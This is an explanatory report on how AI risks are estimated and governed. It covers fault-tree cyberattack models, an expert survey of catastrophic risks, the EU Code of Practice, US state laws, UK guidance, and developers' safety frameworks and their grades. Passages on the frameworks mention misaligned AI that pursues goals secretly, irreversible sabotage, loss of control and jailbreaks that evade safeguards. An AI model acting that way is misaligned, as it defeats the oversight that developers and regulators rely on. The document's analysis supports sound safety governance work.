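In one check on its reviewers, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests that an attentive reviewer can spot some bad numbers, but it does not show that the other nine were right.

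No one has yet tested the nine models against actual losses. A fair test would be difficult because the models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders do not respond with new defences. Losses lower than predicted could mean that the estimates were wrong or that defenders had added new defences. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and consider the results more useful for setting priorities. Setting priorities also requires care in the eight scenarios without human estimates, because the shape of the ranges may have influenced whether AI appeared to raise or lower the risk.

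### What 272 experts believed about 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts directly about the final harm, without tracing the chain of events leading to it. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a three-round survey in which they could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. From a list of 24 risks, they estimated severity only for those within their expertise.

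According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the results online, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030. An expert who gave 15 points to "catastrophic" was assigning that level a 15% probability. Negligible harm includes financial losses below $10,000, and substantial harm includes 1 to 99 casualties. Catastrophic harm includes more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, or a total surveillance state.

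If organisations and governments added no safeguards specific to AI, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" safeguards, both averages fell to about 12%, but all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

These numbers summarise the experts' beliefs. Saeri and colleagues say the numbers are not calibrated frequencies, which would require evidence that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the experts' average answer. It does not show that the true probability is likely to be in that range, because the experts could all be wrong in the same direction.

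The average also doesn't show how the experts differed. It would be 20% if every expert said 20%, but also if one in five was certain of catastrophe and the rest ruled it out. A decision-maker might reasonably respond differently to these two cases.

The "severe" level ends at $10 billion in financial losses and the "catastrophic" level begins at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no clear place. A single severity level can also cover very different events. An expert who thought a $100 billion loss likely and a million deaths very unlikely would still give "catastrophic" a high probability.

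The 18 risks can overlap, so their probabilities should not be combined as if they were independent. One AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and several other headings. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they overlapped as much as possible, that chance could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the largest single risk. The survey did not include a question about this combined chance.

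The forecast period has four years left, so nobody can check the estimates of catastrophe yet. Saeri and colleagues found them broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than a match with actual events would be. Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, although for a much worse catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

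A companion paper, *Unmitigated?* (2026), compares the survey's results with the AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge, which is a reasonable way to find neglected topics. The survey is less useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because the experts estimated harm from AI worldwide rather than from any single model.

### Whether the numbers help

Advocates of quantification argue that mistakes are easier to find in numerical predictions than in verbal ones. If a company predicts that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, almost any outcome will fit. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and consistent records show no change, its makers have to revise it. Numbers also make it easier to see where people disagree, because two people can both call an event "unlikely" while having different probabilities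 in mind.

The other main argument, made by Touzet and colleagues, is that scenarios without estimates cannot support choices between risks, costs and benefits. With an estimate, the company in the invoice example can compare an expected loss of $107,000 with the cost of phoning suppliers. It could not make that comparison using only a red cell on a heat map.

Critics reply that precise arithmetic cannot make up for missing data. The US Department of Defense took this view of software failures long before anyone applied PRA to language models. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that AI adds further difficulties, because developers lack a complete account of how their models work, and models may behave differently outside the laboratory.

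Unknown pathways are a more serious problem than imprecise inputs, because an analyst can give a doubtful input a wide range but can't do this for a route that is missing from the tree. PRA has a partial remedy called a leak term, an extra probability for unlisted causes. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. They also leave out the likely link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although an easier attack will probably attract more criminals.

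Splitting a risk into steps gives experts narrower questions, which they find easier, but it can also lead them to imagine different attacks when they answer. Multiplying their answers may then give an estimate for an attack that none of them had in mind. An expert who estimates the total directly can allow for routes that nobody listed, but other people will find it harder to see how the expert reached the number. Researchers could test both methods on past attacks with known losses, using experts who don't know the outcomes, and see which estimates come closer.

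Some of the benefits advocates describe do not require numbers. Drawing the fault tree for the invoices would show that all three safeguards rely on the supplier's mailbox being secure, and the company could fix that without estimating how often criminals break in. Murray and colleagues also say that building a risk model is valuable before anyone quantifies it. Numbers are worth adding when a team can measure some of the steps, or when the decision depends on how large the risk is. They are least convincing for a catastrophe that has never happened, because a wrong estimate may go unnoticed until it is too late.

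### Two positions in between

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss how to sort AI systems into risk tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers should estimate likelihood and severity where they can. If the error in those estimates would be unacceptably large, they should use a representative set of scenarios and judge how far each has come true. If that is also impossible, they should base the tiers on what the model can do.

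Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity a good candidate for numerical risk estimates because analysts can compare with past attacks and there are systems for reporting new ones. Small AI-assisted attacks will also probably come before large ones, which gives analysts a chance to correct their estimates. Loss of control over an AI is harder to quantify because the possible outcomes vary so much. Damage to fundamental rights may not fit a numerical scale at all.

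They also recommend safety buffers, which put borderline systems into the higher tier. The buffer should be larger when measurement is poor or the possible harm is severe. Suppose the payment company's limit is one forged payment a year. Its first estimate of 0.2 is below the limit, but the upper end of its range is 1.25, so a cautious buffer would put the agent in the higher tier. That would be right if the mailbox problem exists, even though the company had not thought of it. But with a 5% weakness and ten forged payments a year, the same buffer would still badly understate the danger.

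This order of preference is sensible, but it is not an independent assessment of the AI methods described above, because Malcolm Murray and Anna Katariina Wisakanto helped write the report.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung take a more cautious position in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold limits how much risk is acceptable, such as how far a model may raise the chance of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the latter when deciding about a model. Risk estimates could inform these decisions more directly if they become more reliable.

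The payment company could similarly use its numbers to design a test instead of predicting its losses. Suppose it will accept an expected loss of $20,000 a year. With 200 forgeries a year at $50,000 each, no more than one in 500 may get past all three safeguards. If the company sends 1,500 realistic forgeries through the whole system and none succeeds, it can be about 95% confident that the rate is below that limit. The approver would see only the few dozen that got past the agent and the program. The test forgeries would have to include invoices from a hacked mailbox, so the test's designers would have to think of that attack beforehand.

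## What standards and laws ask of a risk assessment

None of the main international standards requires a developer to give a numerical probability, and neither do the rules that the European Union and three American states have written for the most capable AI models. Some of them do require a judgement of likelihood. A developer can meet that requirement with the word "unlikely", but not with a table that has no likelihood axis.

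### Two meanings of risk

Ziosi and colleagues explain that the standards define risk in two different ways. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management for any organisation, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as harm. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines it by the probability and severity of harm.

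Suppose a reviewer establishes that nobody can reverse an agent's payments. Under the first definition, this is already a finding about risk, because it bears on whether the company will meet its objectives. Under the second, the reviewer has described a hazard and part of its severity but still has to estimate the risk.

| Document | Meaning of risk | Forms of estimate | Role in the release decision |
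|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 (2018) | Effect of uncertainty on objectives | Words, numbers or both, with likelihood as one factor among several | None specific; it describes a process |
| IEC 31010 (2019) | As in ISO 31000 | A catalogue of techniques, including checklists, matrices and fault trees | None; it helps users choose a technique |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014) | Probability and severity of harm | No fixed form | Indirect, through the product standards that follow it |
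| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | As in ISO 31000 | As in ISO 31000, with guidance for AI | None specific; it describes a process |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Effect of uncertainty | Consequences and, where it applies, a realistic likelihood | The company must meet its own requirements before deployment |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences | Words, numbers or a mixture | The organisation should decide whether to proceed |
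| NIST's generative AI profile (2024) | As in the framework | As in the framework | Suggests minimum thresholds for a go/no-go decision |

Of these documents, ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one a company can be certified against. The certificate shows that an auditor found a working system for managing AI, but it is little evidence of whether a particular model was fit to release. The standard's qualification about likelihood lets a company argue that no realistic likelihood exists for a new kind of model, though an auditor could reasonably ask why.

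Both ISO/IEC AI standards mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task. Ziosi and colleagues note that the standards largely predate general-purpose models. A review under such standards begins with the system's intended use, which is hard to specify for a general-purpose model.

Safety engineers sometimes set goals that contain no probability. Ziosi and colleagues give the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life". A structural heat map has a column for dependence on a single safeguard, which is the kind of weakness this goal forbids. A company could adopt such a goal when planning its review, then use the map to find functions that violate it.

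NIST's framework addresses the release decision most directly. It calls on organisations to determine whether development or deployment should go ahead, and advises them to stop safely when a system presents unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones. But the framework is voluntary, and each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. It also calls for the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact. The generative AI profile states that some risks are unknown and others are hard to estimate, so many users can probably offer only a rough rating with reasons.

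### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act goes further. It places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models so capable that they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a provider can meet those duties.

The European Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) says the chapter then applied to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which included every frontier model. The drafters stress in a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* that signing is voluntary, but providers must still meet their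 duties under the Act. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers. Following the Code helps a provider show that it complies with the Act, but is not conclusive proof.

#### Estimating the risk

A company that signs the Code must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues allow a risk score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, and the estimate can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. Their simplest example is a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical". Another pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and the most precise pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

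Developers can choose the format of their risk estimate, but they must still estimate probability, so even a one-word score needs a judgement of likelihood behind it. A developer who coloured a cell red because a model's actions are irreversible, then submitted "critical" as a qualitative score on that basis alone, would not meet this duty. The Code recognises the precautionary principle for risks on which the scientific data do not permit a complete assessment. In those cases it calls for developers to extrapolate trends in AI development and adoption when they identify risks, but it does not excuse them from estimating.

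The Code expressly permits ratings in words, so a regulator could hardly reject one just for lacking numbers. But signatories must also use methods that are at least state of the art. If numerical models of cyberattacks, such as those by Murray and colleagues, prove reliable, a developer that still relies on "unlikely" may have to explain why.

#### Deciding what is acceptable

Probability has a smaller role in the next step, judging whether a risk is acceptable. Companies define risk tiers by what a model can do, and may also include its tendencies or an estimate of risk. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Companies may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, except for four risks that the Code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

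A developer must therefore estimate how likely a harm is and take the estimate into account, but the threshold for release can be defined entirely in terms of capability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend a similar approach, and Anderljung was also a vice-chair for the Code.

The developer has to judge each risk separately as well as the overall risk, and justify both judgements. The Code has no formula for combining the separate risks, so each developer has to write and defend its own rule.

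It must also leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests understated its abilities, or users get around the safeguards. In a hypothetical example, a developer's higher tier for cyberattacks begins when a model solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model solves 42%. In earlier reviews, outside testers got scores about 5 percentage points higher than the company's own staff did with the same models, and better tools added another 6 points within months of release. Adding both to the new model's 42% gives 53%, so the developer should treat the model as being in the higher tier. It would allow for evaded safeguards separately, by assuming that its filters stop fewer attacks than they did in testing.

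#### Justifying the release

A signatory may release a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it has to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

The company makes this determination itself, but it must explain it to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. Before the model goes on the market, the company writes a report with a detailed justification, including the size of the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report also explains how the company reached its decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. It compares the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers draw out its full abilities. For each relevant test, the company includes at least five random samples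 of the model's inputs and outputs, so officials can read some of the evidence instead of relying on a score.

### Where a structural heat map would fit the Code

The Code's safety chapter covers models, so it doesn't apply to a company that builds a payment agent on somebody else's model. But the model's provider has to consider the software customers are likely to put the model into. A structural map suits this part of the work, and its columns would naturally include how hard a harm is to reverse, the model's access to tools and the level of human oversight. The Code's appendices list the first as a characteristic of systemic risk and the other two as sources of risk.

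| Step in the Code | What a structural heat map contributes | What the developer still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks and write scenarios | Features that would make a scenario worse | The scenarios themselves |
| Estimate probability and severity | Some evidence on severity, from reversibility and scale | A judgement of likelihood, in words or numbers |
| Define acceptance criteria | Measurable marks for autonomy and safeguards | Tiers based on capability, including one not yet reached |
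| Apply a safety margin | The worst mark wherever evidence is missing | Allowances for later improvements and for weak tests |
| Justify the release | Release blocks, named owners and the evidence for each mark | Why the remaining risk is acceptable, and what would change that |

The capability tiers may take more work than the likelihood judgement. Permission to move money depends on how a customer sets up an agent and does not change what the model is capable of. A provider could complete every row of the invented map for the email-and-payments agent without producing any of the required capability tiers.

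The missing likelihood estimates are easier to supply, at least formally. Under each scenario, the provider could add a line such as "unlikely in the first year, because the model completed none of 40 full attacks in testing". This meets the requirement for a qualitative estimate, and the stated reason lets readers question it. They could object that zero successes in 40 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and that criminals may try thousands of times.

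Adding such a line brings back the weak guess that the structural map was meant to avoid. Keeping the estimate outside the coloured cells would limit this problem, because nobody could multiply it by a mark for autonomy. The provider would use the map to decide what to examine and the written estimate to meet the Code.

### California, New York and Illinois

American states have relied more on publication. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, explains California's approach in SB 53. The state trusts AI companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies powers to check the companies' claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

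SB 53 does not require a probability estimate. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. "Foreseeable" and "material" are loose judgements of likelihood, and the law sets no percentage for either.

California requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes its capability thresholds and how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment by the time it releases a new model. The main difference from the EU Code is that California does not require the developer to determine that the risk is acceptable before release.

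The three laws differ in timing and in whether they require an independent check of the company's work. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the dates for California and New York, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the audit rule.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Published framework | Annual independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Required | Not required |
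| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Required of developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Required | Required of large developers from 2028 |

A developer could include a structural heat map in its California framework, next to the capability thresholds. SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own published frameworks, so for them a rule such as "no irreversible payments with fewer than two independent safeguards" would become a commitment that the state could enforce. Enforceability is a good reason to publish such rules, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to replace them with vague ones. *Trust but Verify* leaves questions for California to work out as it applies the law, including how much detail the frameworks should contain.

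Structural ratings may be easier to audit than probabilities. An auditor can switch off a safeguard in a test environment and see whether another one catches the error. If an expert estimates a 2% chance of an accident, the auditor can check how the expert arrived at the figure but has no comparable way to check whether it is right.

### Percentages for British officials

The UK government does attach percentages to likelihood, but for its own projects. Its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which came out on 8 September, is guidance for public-sector teams that build, buy or run AI. The team scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. It can use this scale for likelihood:

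| Score | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare | Below 5% |
| 2 | Unlikely | 5% to 20% |
| 3 | Possible | 20% to 50% |
| 4 | Likely | 50% to 80% |
| 5 | Almost certain | Above 80% |

Printing percentages next to the words should reduce misunderstandings, as it did in Budescu's experiments. But the scale doesn't specify a time period. In the first calculation for the invoice agent, the company expected to pay 0.2 forged invoices a year. The chance of paying at least one is about 18% over one year, which scores 2, and about 63% over five years, which scores 4. Two teams could agree on every fact about the agent and still give it different scores because they assumed different periods.

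The lowest band also groups together the probabilities that matter most for catastrophes. The forecasts of an AI disaster by 2030 that ran from 0.01% to 0.35% would all score 1, and so would a forecast of 4%.

The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* says that AI projects lack historical data and suggests combining records from the service, tests of the model, expert judgement and trials with users. Teams then compare each risk with the department's risk appetite, which the board should ideally approve, and decide whether to avoid, limit, transfer or accept the risk. Ziosi and colleagues leave out transfer and acceptance when they discuss safety, because neither reduces the harm. For example, if a department makes its supplier liable for a faulty benefits system, claimants can still lose their payments.

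Companies that build frontier models face no equivalent British law. The UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, according to *Guardrails for growth*, a report of 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The government's AI Security Institute tests models, but it depends on developers' cooperation and has no guaranteed access before release.

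The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps, including missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, and a lack of safety evidence before release. It wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, whereas in the EU and the three American states developers write the thresholds.

Another gap concerns releases that nobody can undo. When a developer lets people download a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot get the copies back, so recall, one of the remedies in the EU Code, would achieve very little. A release review could also mark how reversible the release is, alongside the marks for what the model does.

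The committee's proposals, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, are recommendations to the government. On 30 November, in an exchange that the committee's chair published (Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*), Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced four principles for AI safety: human control at every level, transparency about risks, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. Control includes being able to tell when an AI is going wrong and to intervene, which closely matches the detectability and autonomy columns of a structural map. Burnham set no threshold for either and presented the principles as the start of a conversation before the UK's G20 presidency in 2027.

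## What studies of developers' safety frameworks find

Developers write their own thresholds, so the outcome of a release review depends heavily on the company's own rules. Companies set out these rules in documents usually called safety frameworks, which they apply only to extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A payment agent's loss of $50,000 to a forger is far below that threshold.

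### From a scorecard to two reports

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included a scorecard that was close to a heat map without probabilities. It had a row for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each row had two ratings, one without safeguards and one with them, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. The levels described what a model could do or help someone to do, not how often harm would follow. The ratings in the framework's sample scorecard were invented.

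| Category | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High | Medium |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium | Low |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low |

OpenAI could release this model, because no rating after safeguards is above medium. If testers found a way around the cyber safeguards and the rating went back to high, OpenAI could keep developing the model but not release it. A critical rating after safeguards would stop development too. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 text, counts the separate thresholds for release and further training among the framework's strengths. The scorecard also avoided arithmetic on ranks, since the worst rating decided the outcome. But a release could depend entirely on whether a safeguard lowered one rating from high to medium, and a one-word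 rating could not show the evidence behind it.

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the scorecard with a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no practical part in its decisions. A level that triggers no action can still be useful, though, because it shows that models are getting closer to one that does.

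Both the old and new versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allow the company to release a model with dangerous abilities if it judges the protections good enough. The old version required a risk rating of medium or lower after safeguards, while the new one requires OpenAI to find that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Fortune (2025) presented the new version as more permissive, since OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk and would now consider releasing a "high risk" one with suitable protections. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because the old limit already took safeguards into account. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentary, objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify how much assurance is enough.

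### How three developers decide now

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It chose these areas using five criteria, including that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Each area has two thresholds: High, for abilities that significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical, for abilities that could create a new kind of danger. A model reaches High in the biological and chemical area if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021.

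Before a release, staff run automated tests and compare the results with scores, set in advance, that suggest the model may have crossed a threshold. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, but still treat the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. An internal Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has reached the threshold. It can weigh evidence other than the test scores or ask for a deeper investigation.

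A model that has reached High needs adequate safeguards before release. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, how well that protection works, and the risk that remains. The advisory group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A model at Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI has to halt development until it has specified them.

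OpenAI expected to revise these rules before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach beyond the current framework. Sixteen days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released its first Critical model, GPT-6 Astra, after judging the model's safeguards sufficient under the existing rules.

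Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) takes a different approach. Version 3.4, still current in early December, has a table with one column for what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and another for what it thinks every leading developer should do. The thresholds cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research.

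For each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, or that their AI will not carry out sabotage with irreversible effects. It commits itself to less. For known biological weapons, it promises to maintain or improve its existing filters, access controls and security. It also publishes Risk Reports, which explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks.

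| Developer | Dangers with thresholds | What a threshold leads to | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development | Leadership, after advice from an internal group and under oversight from a board committee |
| Anthropic | Known and new chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Company plans, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Anthropic, which publishes its reasons and aims to have outsiders review them |
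| Google DeepMind | Cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Recommended security levels, and safeguards that "may include" listed measures | Unclear which body can stop a release without the executives |

The Google DeepMind row draws on two studies that graded companies' frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes the company's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, and its framework's discretionary wording. The question of who can stop a release comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which also recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

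The companies also follow rules outside these voluntary documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, has risk tiers for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that the EU Code singles out. The manipulation tiers cover a risk related to persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its main framework in 2025.

### Two sets of grades

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), researchers at SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria that they had adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores range from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. The researchers gave equal weight to risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. One researcher did the initial scoring for governance and another for the rest, and two more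 checked that they had treated the companies consistently.

The median overall score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%, so most firms could have improved a great deal by adopting what others already do. Meta scored highest on defining its risk tolerance, with 22%, because it described the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent. OpenAI scored 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. No company gave a maximum acceptable combination of probability and severity, and almost none described asking outsiders how much risk would be acceptable.

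The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, assesses companies' conduct more broadly. For its Summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public evidence and a company survey. Only four of the index's 37 indicators concern safety frameworks.

| Company | SaferAI: whole framework | SaferAI: risk analysis and evaluation | Future of Life Institute: framework | Future of Life Institute: overall |
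|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | D | F |

Both studies put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but which of the two leads depends on how the parts are weighted. If SaferAI had left out governance and averaged the other three parts, OpenAI would have led by 33% to 29%. Scored risk matrices are sensitive to weights in the same way. SaferAI also graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

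The Institute's experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether a C means they all gave a C or some gave a B and others a D. SaferAI is much more open and publishes a reason for each of its 780 scores.

Neither set of grades shows whether releases are safe. SaferAI scored written commitments, which a company may break. For example, xAI had promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally publish them. A company could also have careful private practices and a poor score. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge both problems and add that they checked whether a process existed without judging its quality. A company could therefore earn credit for a clear capability threshold that was too high to catch a dangerous model.

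### Whether the grades are fair to rules in words

Both studies favor frameworks that use numbers. The Institute tells Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones". SaferAI has separate qualitative and quantitative criteria, so a framework can do well on one set and badly on the other.

The invented rule for the payment agent keeps irreversible payments switched off unless the company has at least two independent safeguards, which an auditor can test. In SaferAI's scheme, a framework made up of such rules could earn full marks for qualitative thresholds but would lose marks on every criterion that requires a quantity. It would also get no marks on the criterion of expressing risk tolerance as severity combined with probability.

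This seems unfair if the purpose is to make a company's decisions predictable, because anyone can work out what the rule requires. It is fairer if the purpose is to reveal how much risk the company accepts, because the rule would permit two safeguards whether they both miss one forgery in a thousand or one in twenty.

SaferAI's scoring can also give a well-defined verbal scale credit as a quantitative threshold. Google DeepMind got 50% for quantitative security thresholds because it refers to security levels from the research organisation RAND. Those levels form an ordinal scale based on how capable an attacker the defences should withstand.

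A numerical threshold can also be less protective than it looks. SaferAI's example of a measurable safeguard is a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. How much protection this gives depends on the number of attempts. At a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is about 99%.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is similarly hard to apply. One way to cross it is for AI to progress at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year brings progress equivalent to using 9 times as much computing power, a doubled rate would bring two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times as much. Someone still has to judge how fast progress would have been without AI researchers, which nobody can observe.

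Missing numbers explain only part of the low marks. The frameworks also had weaknesses that could all be fixed without numbers. All 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% on finding new kinds of risk. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, although Anthropic got 75%. No company promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

A better test of a threshold, which neither study ran, would be whether different people apply it in the same way. Researchers could give ten outsiders the same framework and test results, and ask each one separately whether the company may release the model. The threshold would be clear enough to hold the company to if nine of them gave the same answer, but not if they split evenly, whether or not it contained numbers.

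### The model and its setting

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but the danger also depends on who can use the model and what it can reach. SaferAI found that 10 of the 12 companies it assessed scored 10% or less on monitoring outside changes that affect risk, such as more skilled attackers or ways to draw out a model's abilities with fewer resources. Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Cohere listed safeguards without specifying which apply at each capability level.

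Some of OpenAI's rules do take the setting into account. The company will reassess a model if it plans to let customers retrain it, release its weights or add significant features. The Safety Advisory Group can also recommend a more limited release, and OpenAI can argue that a model is safe because only trusted users have access or because it lacks permission to take harmful actions. But these rules don't clearly require a new review when a customer connects an existing model to a bank account, because OpenAI has not changed anything.

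Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI comes closer to a structural test. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals autonomously and secretly. The first two conditions depend on how an organisation uses the AI, so the same model could meet them in one company but not in another. They resemble the authority column of a heat map, though Anthropic doesn't define levels for them.

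Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, released their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. Under the framework, reviewers analyse a possible harm by considering the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat (such as a criminal or the model itself), and the capability that makes the harm possible.

The framework has two kinds of limit. Yellow lines are early warnings and red lines mark risks that nobody should accept. They divide the results into three zones, each with its own response:

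- **Green:** routine deployment with continued monitoring.
- **Yellow:** stronger safeguards and controlled deployment.
- **Red:** suspension of deployment, development or both.

Suppose a model can find serious flaws in industrial control software. If only a small group of vetted engineers can use it and it has no connection to live equipment, the environment and the threat source are both fairly favourable. If the developer opens it to the public and connects it to the internet, its capability stays the same but the other two elements get worse, which gives reviewers a reason to move it to a more serious zone. A threshold for capability alone would give the same result in both cases. Considering all three elements takes more work, because reviewers have to define a dangerous environment as carefully as a dangerous capability, and the zones are only as consistent as those definitions.

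### Shifting baselines

Some companies judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what already exists. This makes sense for a single decision, because withholding a model may protect nobody if criminals can already download an equally capable one. But the result depends on the baseline, which other companies' releases keep changing.

Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year without AI, and each developer may release a model if it raises the current number by no more than 10%. If the first release brings the total to 110, the second developer may raise it to 121. After five releases the total could be 161, although each developer kept to its limit. If every developer had to measure the increase from the original 100, the limit would stay at 110.

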